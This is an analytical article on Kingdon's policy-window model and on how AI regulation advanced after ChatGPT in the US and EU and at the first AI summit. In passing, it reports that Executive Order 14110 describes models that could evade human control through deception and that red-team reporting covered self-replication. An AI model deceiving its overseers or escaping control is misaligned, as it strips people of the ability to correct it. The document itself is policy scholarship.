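# Timing and policy windows in AI governance advocacy

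## What a policy window is and how Kingdon's model explains it

A policy window is a short period in which a government is unusually likely to take up a particular proposal. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) set out what scholars now call the multiple-streams model of policymaking. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence have since adopted the term. Much of their disagreement since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has been about timing. Some would push for laws now, some would wait until conditions improve, and others would prepare proposals for a crisis they expect later.

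Kingdon set out to explain why a proposal can circulate among specialists for years, and even get hearings and an occasional bill, without coming near a vote, and then become law within weeks or months although its merits have hardly changed. For example, conservative think tanks spent years developing plans to shrink the federal government, with little to show for it, until Congress enacted a large package of spending cuts in 1981, within seven months of Ronald Reagan's inauguration. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, in the hands of different people, and that the largest changes come when somebody joins the three during a brief favourable interval.

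### Origins and evidence

The idea that these processes run separately came from the study of organisations. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) examined what they called organised anarchies. Their main example was the university, whose members have unclear goals, only partly understand how it gets results, and take part in its decisions only some of the time. In such an organisation, a decision to be made, such as filling a vacant post, works like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have. The outcome depends on what is in the bin at the time. In their computer simulation of the process, decision-makers often solved no problems because they made a decision before any problem was attached to it, or after the problems had moved to another decision.

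Kingdon applied this picture to the US federal government. In an extract reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon remarks that people develop solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or enlarging an office, and quotes the 1972 article on "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". The solution often comes before the problem, the reverse of what most people expect. Kingdon reduced the original model's four streams (problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice) to three (problems, policies and politics).

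Kingdon based the model on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health or transport, and on 23 case studies, according to SuperSummary's guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. People discussed the administration (the president, presidential staff and political appointees) as important in 94 per cent of the interviews, the highest share for any group. Congress ranked nearly as high. The mass media reached only 26 per cent, and mostly reported what the government was already doing. Interest groups came up often, but more for blocking proposals than for getting new issues onto the agenda. Kingdon concluded that a visible cluster of people, including the president and leading members of Congress, sets the agenda, while a hidden cluster of academics, career officials and congressional staff works out the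 alternatives.

Those percentages record whom insiders thought important, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of influence, and they come from one country, two policy fields and four years. Other scholars have since applied the model much more widely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) reports 334 peer-reviewed articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, covering 66 countries, but acknowledges the complaint that many applications define its concepts loosely.

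### The three streams

The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers regard as problems. In Kingdon's usage, a condition becomes a problem only when people come to believe that something should be done about it. Policymakers can learn of a condition through indicators, which are routinely collected figures such as disease rates or the cost of a programme. They can also learn of it through a focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as a flood, a financial crisis or sometimes only a powerful symbol. *From policy theory to application* (Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) gives the example of Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo who became a symbol of global warming. Policymakers can also get feedback on existing programmes through formal evaluations or informal complaints from the civil service.

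None of these determines how people define the problem. People judge a condition by their values, by comparison with other countries or groups, and by the category they put it in. If a city's buses cannot carry wheelchair users, officials may see a transport problem and think about cost per trip, or see a civil-rights problem and think about equal access. Somebody has to argue for one reading over the other, and political scientists call that person a problem broker.

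Policymakers may take a long time to attend to a condition, even one that everyone calls a problem. Herweg and colleagues describe how Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany promised to bring unemployment down to a stated number, but took up the matter only half a year before the next election. The unemployment figures had been available throughout, but the danger to the people in office had grown. Herweg and colleagues think this is typical, and that a condition is much more likely to get some of a policymaker's scarce attention when it threatens their re-election.

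The policy stream holds the proposals. Kingdon compares it to the "primeval soup" in which molecules floated before life began. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts try ideas out on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then amend them and try again. New proposals mostly recombine old parts. Kingdon calls making officials and experts familiar with a proposal "softening up", and it can take years. A draft bill with no hope of passing may still be worth introducing, because fewer people will find the idea strange the next time someone proposes it.

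Most ideas die in the soup. Herweg and colleagues list four criteria for the ones that last:

- technical feasibility, meaning that specialists believe the proposal would work in practice;
- a fit with the values of the specialist community;
- tolerable cost;
- a reasonable prospect that elected decision-makers will accept it.

They count the policy stream as ready when at least one available proposal meets all four criteria before anyone in power asks for it. An advocate who starts drafting when the window opens is usually too late, because policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

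The politics stream consists of the national mood, organised interests, and turnover in office. Its participants reach agreement by bargaining, whereas the specialists in the policy stream mostly try to persuade one another. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean politicians' sense that large numbers of people are thinking along common lines, and he warned that it may differ from the polls. Herweg and colleagues consider this too strict now that politicians commission polls and act on them. But they also cite research on the German labour-market reforms in which the key actors misread the mood, so politicians can still misjudge public opinion, with real consequences.

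The influence of organised interests depends on how policymakers judge the balance between supporters and opponents. Turnover is the most powerful of the three components. An election, a new administration or a change of committee chair can put a subject on the agenda that the previous officeholders had refused to discuss. Rivalry between two congressional committees that both claim a subject can also stall a bill or speed it up.

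According to Herweg and colleagues, a proposal at this stage needs the active backing of one influential person in elected office, either the minister responsible or a prominent legislator, who is willing to assemble a majority later. They call this person a political entrepreneur and do not require a majority to be in sight yet.

### Coupling, and why windows close

Coupling means joining a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment. Kingdon holds that the greatest policy changes depend on coupling, and that it seldom happens on its own. Policy entrepreneurs do the joining, investing time, energy, reputation or money to get a proposal adopted, from inside or outside government. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon describing them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They act as advocates and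 as brokers between groups that would not otherwise deal with one another.

The barge fee, one of Kingdon's transport cases, illustrates this work. For generations the federal government had built and maintained inland waterways that barge companies used for free. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, this had come to look unfair because barges now competed with railways, which paid all their own capital costs, and because shippers in much of the West gained nothing from a network that stopped at the Missouri River. A user fee was the obvious remedy, but it was not tied to an urgent problem. In 1976 the Senate held hearings on replacing a large lock and dam. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico who was bored by the proceedings, began asking every witness what they thought of a fee. The barge industry badly wanted the new lock, so the fee's supporters could offer it in exchange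 for the fee. In 1978 Congress authorised the lock and imposed a tax on barge fuel in the same law.

Domenici's persistence plainly mattered, and so did the accident that an old lock needed replacing. Kingdon compares entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for the big wave. Power to Persuade takes this to mean that the environment matters more than anything the entrepreneur does, at least in a political system as large as the American one. On that reading, an entrepreneur's skill consists almost entirely of being ready for an opportunity and recognising it, rather than creating one.

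Windows close for several reasons, and Kingdon's list is a useful one to keep in mind:

- participants feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have;
- they try for action, fail, and will not spend more effort on it;
- the event that opened the window drops out of the news;
- the people who were receptive leave office;
- nobody has an acceptable proposal to hand.

An advocate can do something about the last of these but not much about the rest. The first is awkward for anyone who wants a strong law, because a weak measure or even a well-publicised inquiry can satisfy enough people to end the matter. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes Brunner's explanation of Kingdon's space launch image, in which a crew that misses its launch window has to wait until the planets line up again. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows for major change close before anyone exploits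 them.

Success in one policy area can also open a window in a related one, which Kingdon calls spillover. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, politicians who had seen the approach work applied it to trucking and railways in 1980. Advocates in the related area who have a proposal ready can use arguments and coalitions that others have already tested.

Kingdon's model describes tendencies. Most of its current users, including Hemesath (2025) in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, say that change is more likely when the streams are ready, a window is open and an entrepreneur is at work. Critics doubt that anyone can tell a window is open before it shuts.

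### Different kinds of window

A window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream, and advocates need a different kind of proposal for each. When an indicator worsens or a disaster strikes, officials feel pressed to act and look for a solution, so advocates do well if their proposal plausibly addresses that particular problem. When a new government takes office or the national mood shifts, officials arrive with themes and commitments and look for ways to act on them. Advocates then need a proposal that suits the new officials' outlook, and they can often find a problem to attach to it afterwards. Herweg and colleagues add that interest groups do not open windows, because they concentrate on blocking or altering what is already on the agenda.

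Some policy windows open on known dates, such as annual budgets, the renewal of expiring laws, the start of a new Congress and international summits. Others follow a disaster or a resignation and give no notice. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) tested this distinction in Canada, using counts of how often particular issues came up over time, and sorted windows into four types. Routine political windows follow the institutional calendar. Discretionary political windows open when an individual politician chooses to take up a subject. Spillover problem windows draw in an issue related to one already under discussion, and random problem windows follow a crisis or accident. Scheduled windows are useful to advocates with limited staff and money because they can plan ahead, but a scheduled meeting or vote doesn't guarantee public concern or a politician willing to spend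 effort on a given proposal.

Kingdon also distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the much shorter list of subjects moving towards an authoritative decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and counts adoption as successful only when a government selects one idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy.

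In a 2015 article on parliamentary systems, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer built the distinction between agenda-setting and decision-making into Kingdon's model by adding a second coupling process. In an agenda window, a policy entrepreneur joins the three streams. If that works, the result is a worked-out proposal with a backer in office, which opens a decision window. The political entrepreneur then takes over and seeks a majority for that specific text through concessions and package deals, such as softening a clause to win over a doubtful faction or tying the bill to something that faction wants. This stage requires different skills and brings different opponents, since a company that ignored a hearing will send lobbyists once a vote is near. Wide newspaper coverage and several draft bills are signs of an open agenda window, but they are little guide to whether a decision window will follow.

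### Two cases: the 1981 budget and the 1993 health plan

Kingdon added a chapter of new cases to the second edition of his book. In one of them, the Reagan budget of 1981, all three streams were ready.

The problems were pressing and familiar to voters. The economy was stagnant, the federal government ran persistent deficits, and consumer prices rose by more than 13 per cent in 1980. A different government could have seen these problems as a case for price controls or higher taxes rather than spending cuts. In the policy stream, conservative think tanks had been developing proposals to shrink the government for years, so a programme existed when people in power wanted one. The politics changed abruptly in November 1980, when Reagan won the presidency and the Republicans took the Senate for the first time in over 25 years.

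Kingdon names David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, as a key policy entrepreneur. Stockman could use reconciliation, a procedure that let Congress vote once, yes or no, on the entire package of spending changes. This spared the administration a long series of separate fights that it might have lost. Reagan signed the package in August 1981. Summaries of the model tend to give reconciliation less attention than it deserves, because without it the same alignment of streams might well have produced only a handful of small cuts.

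President Clinton's health care initiative of 1993 began from a position that looked almost as good. Rising costs and the number of people without insurance had made health care a prominent problem, and a new president had put reform near the top of the agenda. But in Kingdon's analysis, the specialists did not agree on what the reform should be. Some favoured a single public insurer, others a requirement that employers provide cover, and others regulated competition between private plans. Health care was prominent on the governmental agenda but struggled to reach the decision agenda, and by the autumn of 1994 Congress had given up on reform.

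Kingdon's reading is plausible, but insurers and small businesses also campaigned hard against the plan, and that opposition belongs to the politics stream. A single failure is not enough evidence to tell which of the two caused it. The two cases support a more limited claim, that public concern and a willing president are not enough, and that a divided expert community gives opponents more to exploit.

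In a third case from the chapter, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, the political pressure was for lower taxes, but the proposals that policy entrepreneurs such as Senator Bill Bradley had spent years preparing aimed to make the tax code simpler and fairer. The two came together in a law that, as SuperSummary notes, only partly addressed the anger that had opened the window. People with a finished proposal have a large say in which policies result from public demand for action.

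### Related ideas

Two other theories describe the same stop-and-start pattern. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where it refers to long periods of stability interrupted by sudden bursts of change. In their account, small communities of officials, experts and interested firms run most policy areas and keep change slow. Occasionally critics change how people see an issue, as opponents of nuclear power did when they replaced the promise of cheap energy with the fear of accidents. The critics take the issue to committees, courts or agencies that the old community does not control, attention attracts more attention, and policy changes a lot in a short time.

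In the second edition of his book, Kingdon accepted that punctuated equilibrium describes shifts in the agenda well, but wrote that gradual selection better describes how proposals develop. Baumgartner and Jones explain why a policy area that has been quiet for decades can change so much at once, and why pressure builds up behind institutions that resist it. Kingdon's model is more useful for predicting which of several available proposals will get through.

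Anthony Downs's 1972 article on environmental politics described a five-stage cycle of public attention, which he called the issue-attention cycle. First, a bad condition exists but only experts care about it. Then some event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines, and finally the issue enters a prolonged limbo with occasional revivals of concern. Kingdon's windows close for various reasons, some of them accidental. Downs adds a general reason, which is that enthusiasm fades because people learn what a solution would cost. He also thought that the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage often survive and continue to have some effect after attention fades.

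A policy window is different from the Overton window, though the shared word often causes confusion. The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Michigan, is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to win or keep office. It usually moves slowly, with social values, whereas a policy window is an opportunity to advance a proposal and may last a few months. A proposal can be within the Overton window for twenty years while nobody in power has any reason to take it up, as happened with the barge fee for most of its history.

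A proposal far outside the Overton window will tend to fail Kingdon's tests of fit with specialists' values and likely acceptance by politicians, so softening up partly means making an idea respectable in advance. A crisis can both open a policy window and widen the Overton window. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on how Washington works, argues that most policy change from outside the existing Overton window comes when advocates skilfully exploit a crisis.

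## The window that ChatGPT opened, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within thirteen months, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the British government hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Union agreed on rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The US Congress held many hearings but had passed no comprehensive AI law by the end of 2024.

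### Federal AI policy before ChatGPT

AI was already a familiar subject in Washington before ChatGPT. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023), a political scientist at Purdue University, studied 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on AI.gov. Most were written in the executive branch. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs, from about 2,300 pages, by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. The labels fell into two main groups. "Traditional" labels covered economic growth, technical progress and military competition, while "transformative" labels covered social harm and public participation. A third, "hybrid" group covered topics such as privacy and safety, which officials often discussed as ways of getting people to adopt AI.

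Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the most frequent theme in only 12, while innovation was the most frequent in 40. Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events that officials cited were traditional, as were 84 per cent of the indicators. The press had covered wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but officials cited very few of these incidents. The four most common solutions, which made up 53 per cent of all those mentioned, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

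Schiff explains the gap between talk of ethics and actual proposals with two of Kingdon's criteria for whether a proposal survives, technical feasibility and fit with prevailing values. On feasibility, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that there was broad agreement that ethics should enter AI standards, but that "it is not clear how that should be done". On values, officials could accept a technical fix for biased software more easily than a plan to reduce inequality. Agencies also kept to familiar work. The road-safety regulator, for example, was comfortable addressing the safety of automated vehicles but had no tools for addressing their wider social effects.

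One person did all the coding, and the documents leave out Congress and private lobbying, so the percentages are approximate. They still suggest that officials had adopted the language of AI ethics but few worked-out measures. Schiff thought the window was still open for advocates who could turn their concerns into concrete proposals. The journal accepted the article on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT came out.

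### A focusing event without a disaster

Schiff notes that scholars usually reserve the term "focusing event" for something sudden, uncommon, harmful and confined to one place. ChatGPT's release was sudden, but it injured nobody and was not confined to one place. It worked as a demonstration, because even a senator who had never read an AI strategy document could type in a question and judge the answer. Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*, point out that people needed no programming skills to use it, so a large part of the population could suddenly deal with AI directly. Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*, also connect its immediate popularity to its ease of use, and describe extensive press attention around the world.

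ChatGPT opened a policy window without a disaster to define the problem. When a dam fails, politicians argue about dams, but ChatGPT could be framed as a problem of lost jobs, copied articles, cheating students, election fakes or eventual human extinction, or as no problem at all. This left unusual room for problem brokers, the people who try to persuade policymakers that a condition is a problem they should address.

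In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady for the campaign group Public Citizen, lists three heads of leading AI companies among the statement's signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

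Politicians refused the letter's demand for a pause. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. The May statement proposed no policy, so company heads could sign it without hurting their business. This helped make extinction a respectable subject, but left officials with nothing to enact.

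*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that the United Kingdom changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the idea of a threat to humanity. The sequence of events fits this account, but it could also be explained by the prime minister's search for an international role. The two motives could easily have worked together.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose, from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Such polls give little indication of how strongly people feel. Hardly anyone named AI when pollsters asked what the country's most important problem was, so few members of Congress had reason to feel the electoral threat that Herweg and colleagues emphasise.

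### Hearings, forums and a willing White House

On 16 May 2023 Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned Altman, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Altman said the technology could "cause significant harm to the world" and suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senators remarked on how unusual it was for an industry to ask for regulation. But no bill could have followed the advice of both OpenAI and IBM.

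The hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses, sorting statements into themes. Leach found that senators took up three ideas from company witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. In May, for example, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

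Leach concludes that the industry shaped how senators understood AI. This is probably partly true, but the transcripts are better evidence of shared language than of who persuaded whom. In one example, Senator Cory Booker and an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia both speak of the genie being out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive testified at the third. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, although they included several academics, media trade groups and New Hampshire's chief election official.

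Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the press and the public, where senators listened to executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates. At the first, he asked the general question of whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone present raised a hand. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left it to Senate committees to write any regulation.

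The White House moved faster than Congress because the president can sign an executive order without a majority vote. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. By July, officials were drafting an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In Herweg and colleagues' terms, AI had a political entrepreneur in the executive branch. No member of Congress with comparable authority had taken up a particular bill.

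### What officials had ready and what they improvised

Biden's staff could draw on policy documents that were finished or nearly finished when ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022 the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles that include protection from algorithmic discrimination and the option of a human alternative. In January 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that Congress had requested in a law passed two years earlier. These documents dealt mainly with the use of AI in settings such as hiring, lending and policing. They offered much less guidance on general-purpose models that might help someone build a weapon, the danger that the letters of 2023 had brought to attention.

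The first response to that danger came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, placed the promises alongside NIST's framework, which was also voluntary. The White House attached no penalties, but it got written commitments from the seven companies less than three months after the May meeting, faster than a legislature could have acted.

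Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was much broader. It set out eight principles, including safety, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy, and gave agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines. Its most novel part concerned what the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls dual-use foundation models. These are large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

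Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. A company had to report:

- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what it had done about them.

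Until Commerce settled on better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take just under twelve days to reach the general threshold for models. No company was known to have trained a model that large by October 2023, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

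Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Another provision of his executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This provision extended a cybersecurity order that Donald Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. Using existing powers let the administration avoid asking Congress for new ones, but limited what it could do. The reporting rules gave the government information without creating a licence or a general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A later president could also cancel them, as Trump did in January 2025.

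The terms of Biden's order show how improvised it was. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance that did not exist yet. NIST had 270 days to write it, and until then companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, influence operations and self-replication. NIST had noted the same lack of technical foundations in 2019, but ChatGPT left less time to deal with it.

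Two days after the order, during the Bletchley summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a body within NIST to evaluate the most advanced models, develop testing standards and work with the new British institute. The department created it without an act of Congress, but Congress set aside $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* introduced the institute's consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups. But the institute could not compel a company to submit a model, and $10 million was small compared with the cost of training one.

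### The European law that was already moving

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by use, so software that screens job applicants would face strict requirements and a spam filter almost none. A model that can do both did not fit this scheme well, and officials had noticed the problem before ChatGPT's release. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* traces the first suggestion of separate treatment for general-purpose AI to November 2021, when Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. France took up the question in 2022.

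According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, the Council adopted its position, with some duties for general-purpose systems, on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but governments had already been negotiating the text for months. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, correctly says the proposal came "just after the launch of ChatGPT", though the phrase could suggest that the launch prompted it.

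The chatbot had a clearer effect on the European Parliament, which had yet to settle its own position. In April 2023, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the law would certainly cover models such as ChatGPT, but that nobody yet knew how. By June, Parliament had adopted a separate set of duties for foundation models. OpenAI had meanwhile pressed for changes, and Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, drawing on Commission documents that Time had obtained, wrote that lawmakers had adopted some of its suggested amendments.

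The strongest resistance came late, in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for general-purpose AI models and called for self-regulation through a code of conduct. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change to pressure from AI companies in those countries and warns that it could endanger the whole act. France's reversal fits that explanation. France had pushed for rules on general-purpose AI in 2022, before French entrepreneurs founded Mistral, a company that builds such models.

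Foundation models were one of twelve topics still open when the final talks began on 6 December, according to a Council of the EU negotiating paper. The negotiators dealt with them in the first 22 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments'. But Parliament gave up its demand for risk-management duties on every foundation model. The final law requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them. Only providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, a tenth of the American threshold.

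Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see these rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance but question how enforceable they are. The order of events only partly supports the idea of a shift. European officials had seen the gap before the public did, but the detailed rules followed a year of alarm about a product already in use. They passed because a bill with committees, negotiators and a deadline was already on its way to a vote, and adding a chapter to it was far easier than starting a new bill.

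### Why Congress passed no comprehensive law

American legislators had no such bill in progress, and specialists disagreed about what one should contain. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that proposed an independent oversight body and licences for advanced models. IBM favoured regulating uses of AI. Others wanted existing agencies to apply existing law, or wanted to put privacy and discrimination first. Specialists had been similarly divided over Clinton's health plan in 1993.

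Political conditions were also unfavorable. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House, which removed its speaker in October 2023 and took three weeks to choose another. The next year was an election year. Many members of both parties feared that regulation would give China the lead in AI. And because ChatGPT had harmed nobody, Congress could delay without facing victims or an angry public. The company commitments and the executive order probably made delay easier, since members could feel that somebody was already dealing with the problem. Kingdon lists that feeling first among the reasons windows close.

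Public Citizen reported in February 2026 that lobbyist activity on AI had also grown, by 265 per cent over three years. Software companies employed 30 per cent of the AI lobbyists in 2025, and the rest worked for clients in fields such as health care, finance, media and defence. A comprehensive law would have affected all these fields, so its sponsors would have faced many opponents besides the AI laboratories.

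These causes are hard to rank, but disagreement about frontier AI cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024 Senate committees approved two narrower bills, one to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates and another to establish the safety institute in law, but neither was enacted. Congress was struggling to pass almost any free-standing technology bill. State legislators acted where Congress had not, most visibly in California with SB 1047.

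### Who used the window best?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT's release was a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. They examine how companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon act in each of Kingdon's streams, using trends in the companies' research activity and lobbying spending.

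In the problem stream, Khanal and colleagues describe companies that hire leading researchers, pay for academic work and advertise heavily in the news media, all of which can discourage criticism. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a summary of the article, cites Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had raised concerns about large language models. In the policy stream, the companies own the digital infrastructure that governments depend on, so their solutions look feasible and cheap. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance politicians and exchange staff with government. The article adds a fourth stream, for technology, in which the same companies decide what gets built. If one set of actors influences every stream, the streams are no longer independent, which is a serious problem for Kingdon's model.

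In a sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) extend Kingdon's term to actors that operate across all the streams, at every stage of policymaking and in many policy areas at once. Taeihagh accepts that this power has limits. The National University of Singapore's feature on the work, *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, argues that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still block the companies.

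Money, staff and access are evidence of what companies put into policymaking. To judge whether they gained the most, we have to compare what they asked for with what governments did, and the results are mixed. The companies accepted the July commitments without any threat of penalties, and OpenAI got some of the amendments it sought in Europe. But the licensing agency Altman proposed was never created, and three of the EU's largest governments failed to replace binding rules with the self-regulation their national companies wanted.

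The safety advocates were a few non-profits and academics with small budgets. They failed to get their boldest request, the pause, but did much better at defining the problem. In Schiff's documents, all social and ethical problems together, including AI whose goals differ from human values, made up about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned. Three years later a president had written biological weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control into the legal definition of the models that companies had to report, and the British and American governments had both founded institutes to test for such dangers.

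How much credit they deserve for it is uncertain, because the two camps overlapped. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement while running companies that the resulting rules would cover. Leach and other critics think talk of AI's immense future power helps the industry by drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and fraud, but the signatories may also have meant what they signed.

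On balance, the advocates were the better policy entrepreneurs at getting a danger onto the agenda, while the companies did better when governments chose policy instruments, at least in the United States, where the results were promises and reporting duties. But the companies had the easier task, because anyone content with no federal statute wins whenever Congress fails to agree. Kingdon's interviewees had already described interest groups mainly as blockers. The companies' success in Washington is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. In Brussels, where a law was coming anyway, they had to bargain over its terms and got only part of what they wanted.

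## The AI summits as scheduled windows, 2023 to 2026

The international AI summits had published dates, so advocates could prepare for them months ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that for the release of ChatGPT, a year before the first summit. There have been four summits so far: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In Howlett's terms, the first was a discretionary window, because the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened it by choosing to take up the subject. The later ones were closer to routine windows.

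The fixed date helps because ministers and company heads tend to put off decisions until they have a deadline. The host has invited the world's press and will look foolish if the meeting produces nothing, so its officials usually need more announcements and are open to suggestions. They also have to negotiate a closing text, which gives outsiders specific phrases to lobby for.

But the closing text isn't binding. Governments that sign it don't have to change any law, and the series has no permanent staff to check whether they do what they promised. Each host also chooses its own theme, guests and agenda, so an advocate who has spent a year persuading British officials may have to start again with French ones.

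### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Sunak also wanted the country to lead the world on AI safety. On the first of the two days, the UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and promised to work together on the risks. Officials had clearly settled the wording before the delegates arrived, so it was too late to change it at the summit.

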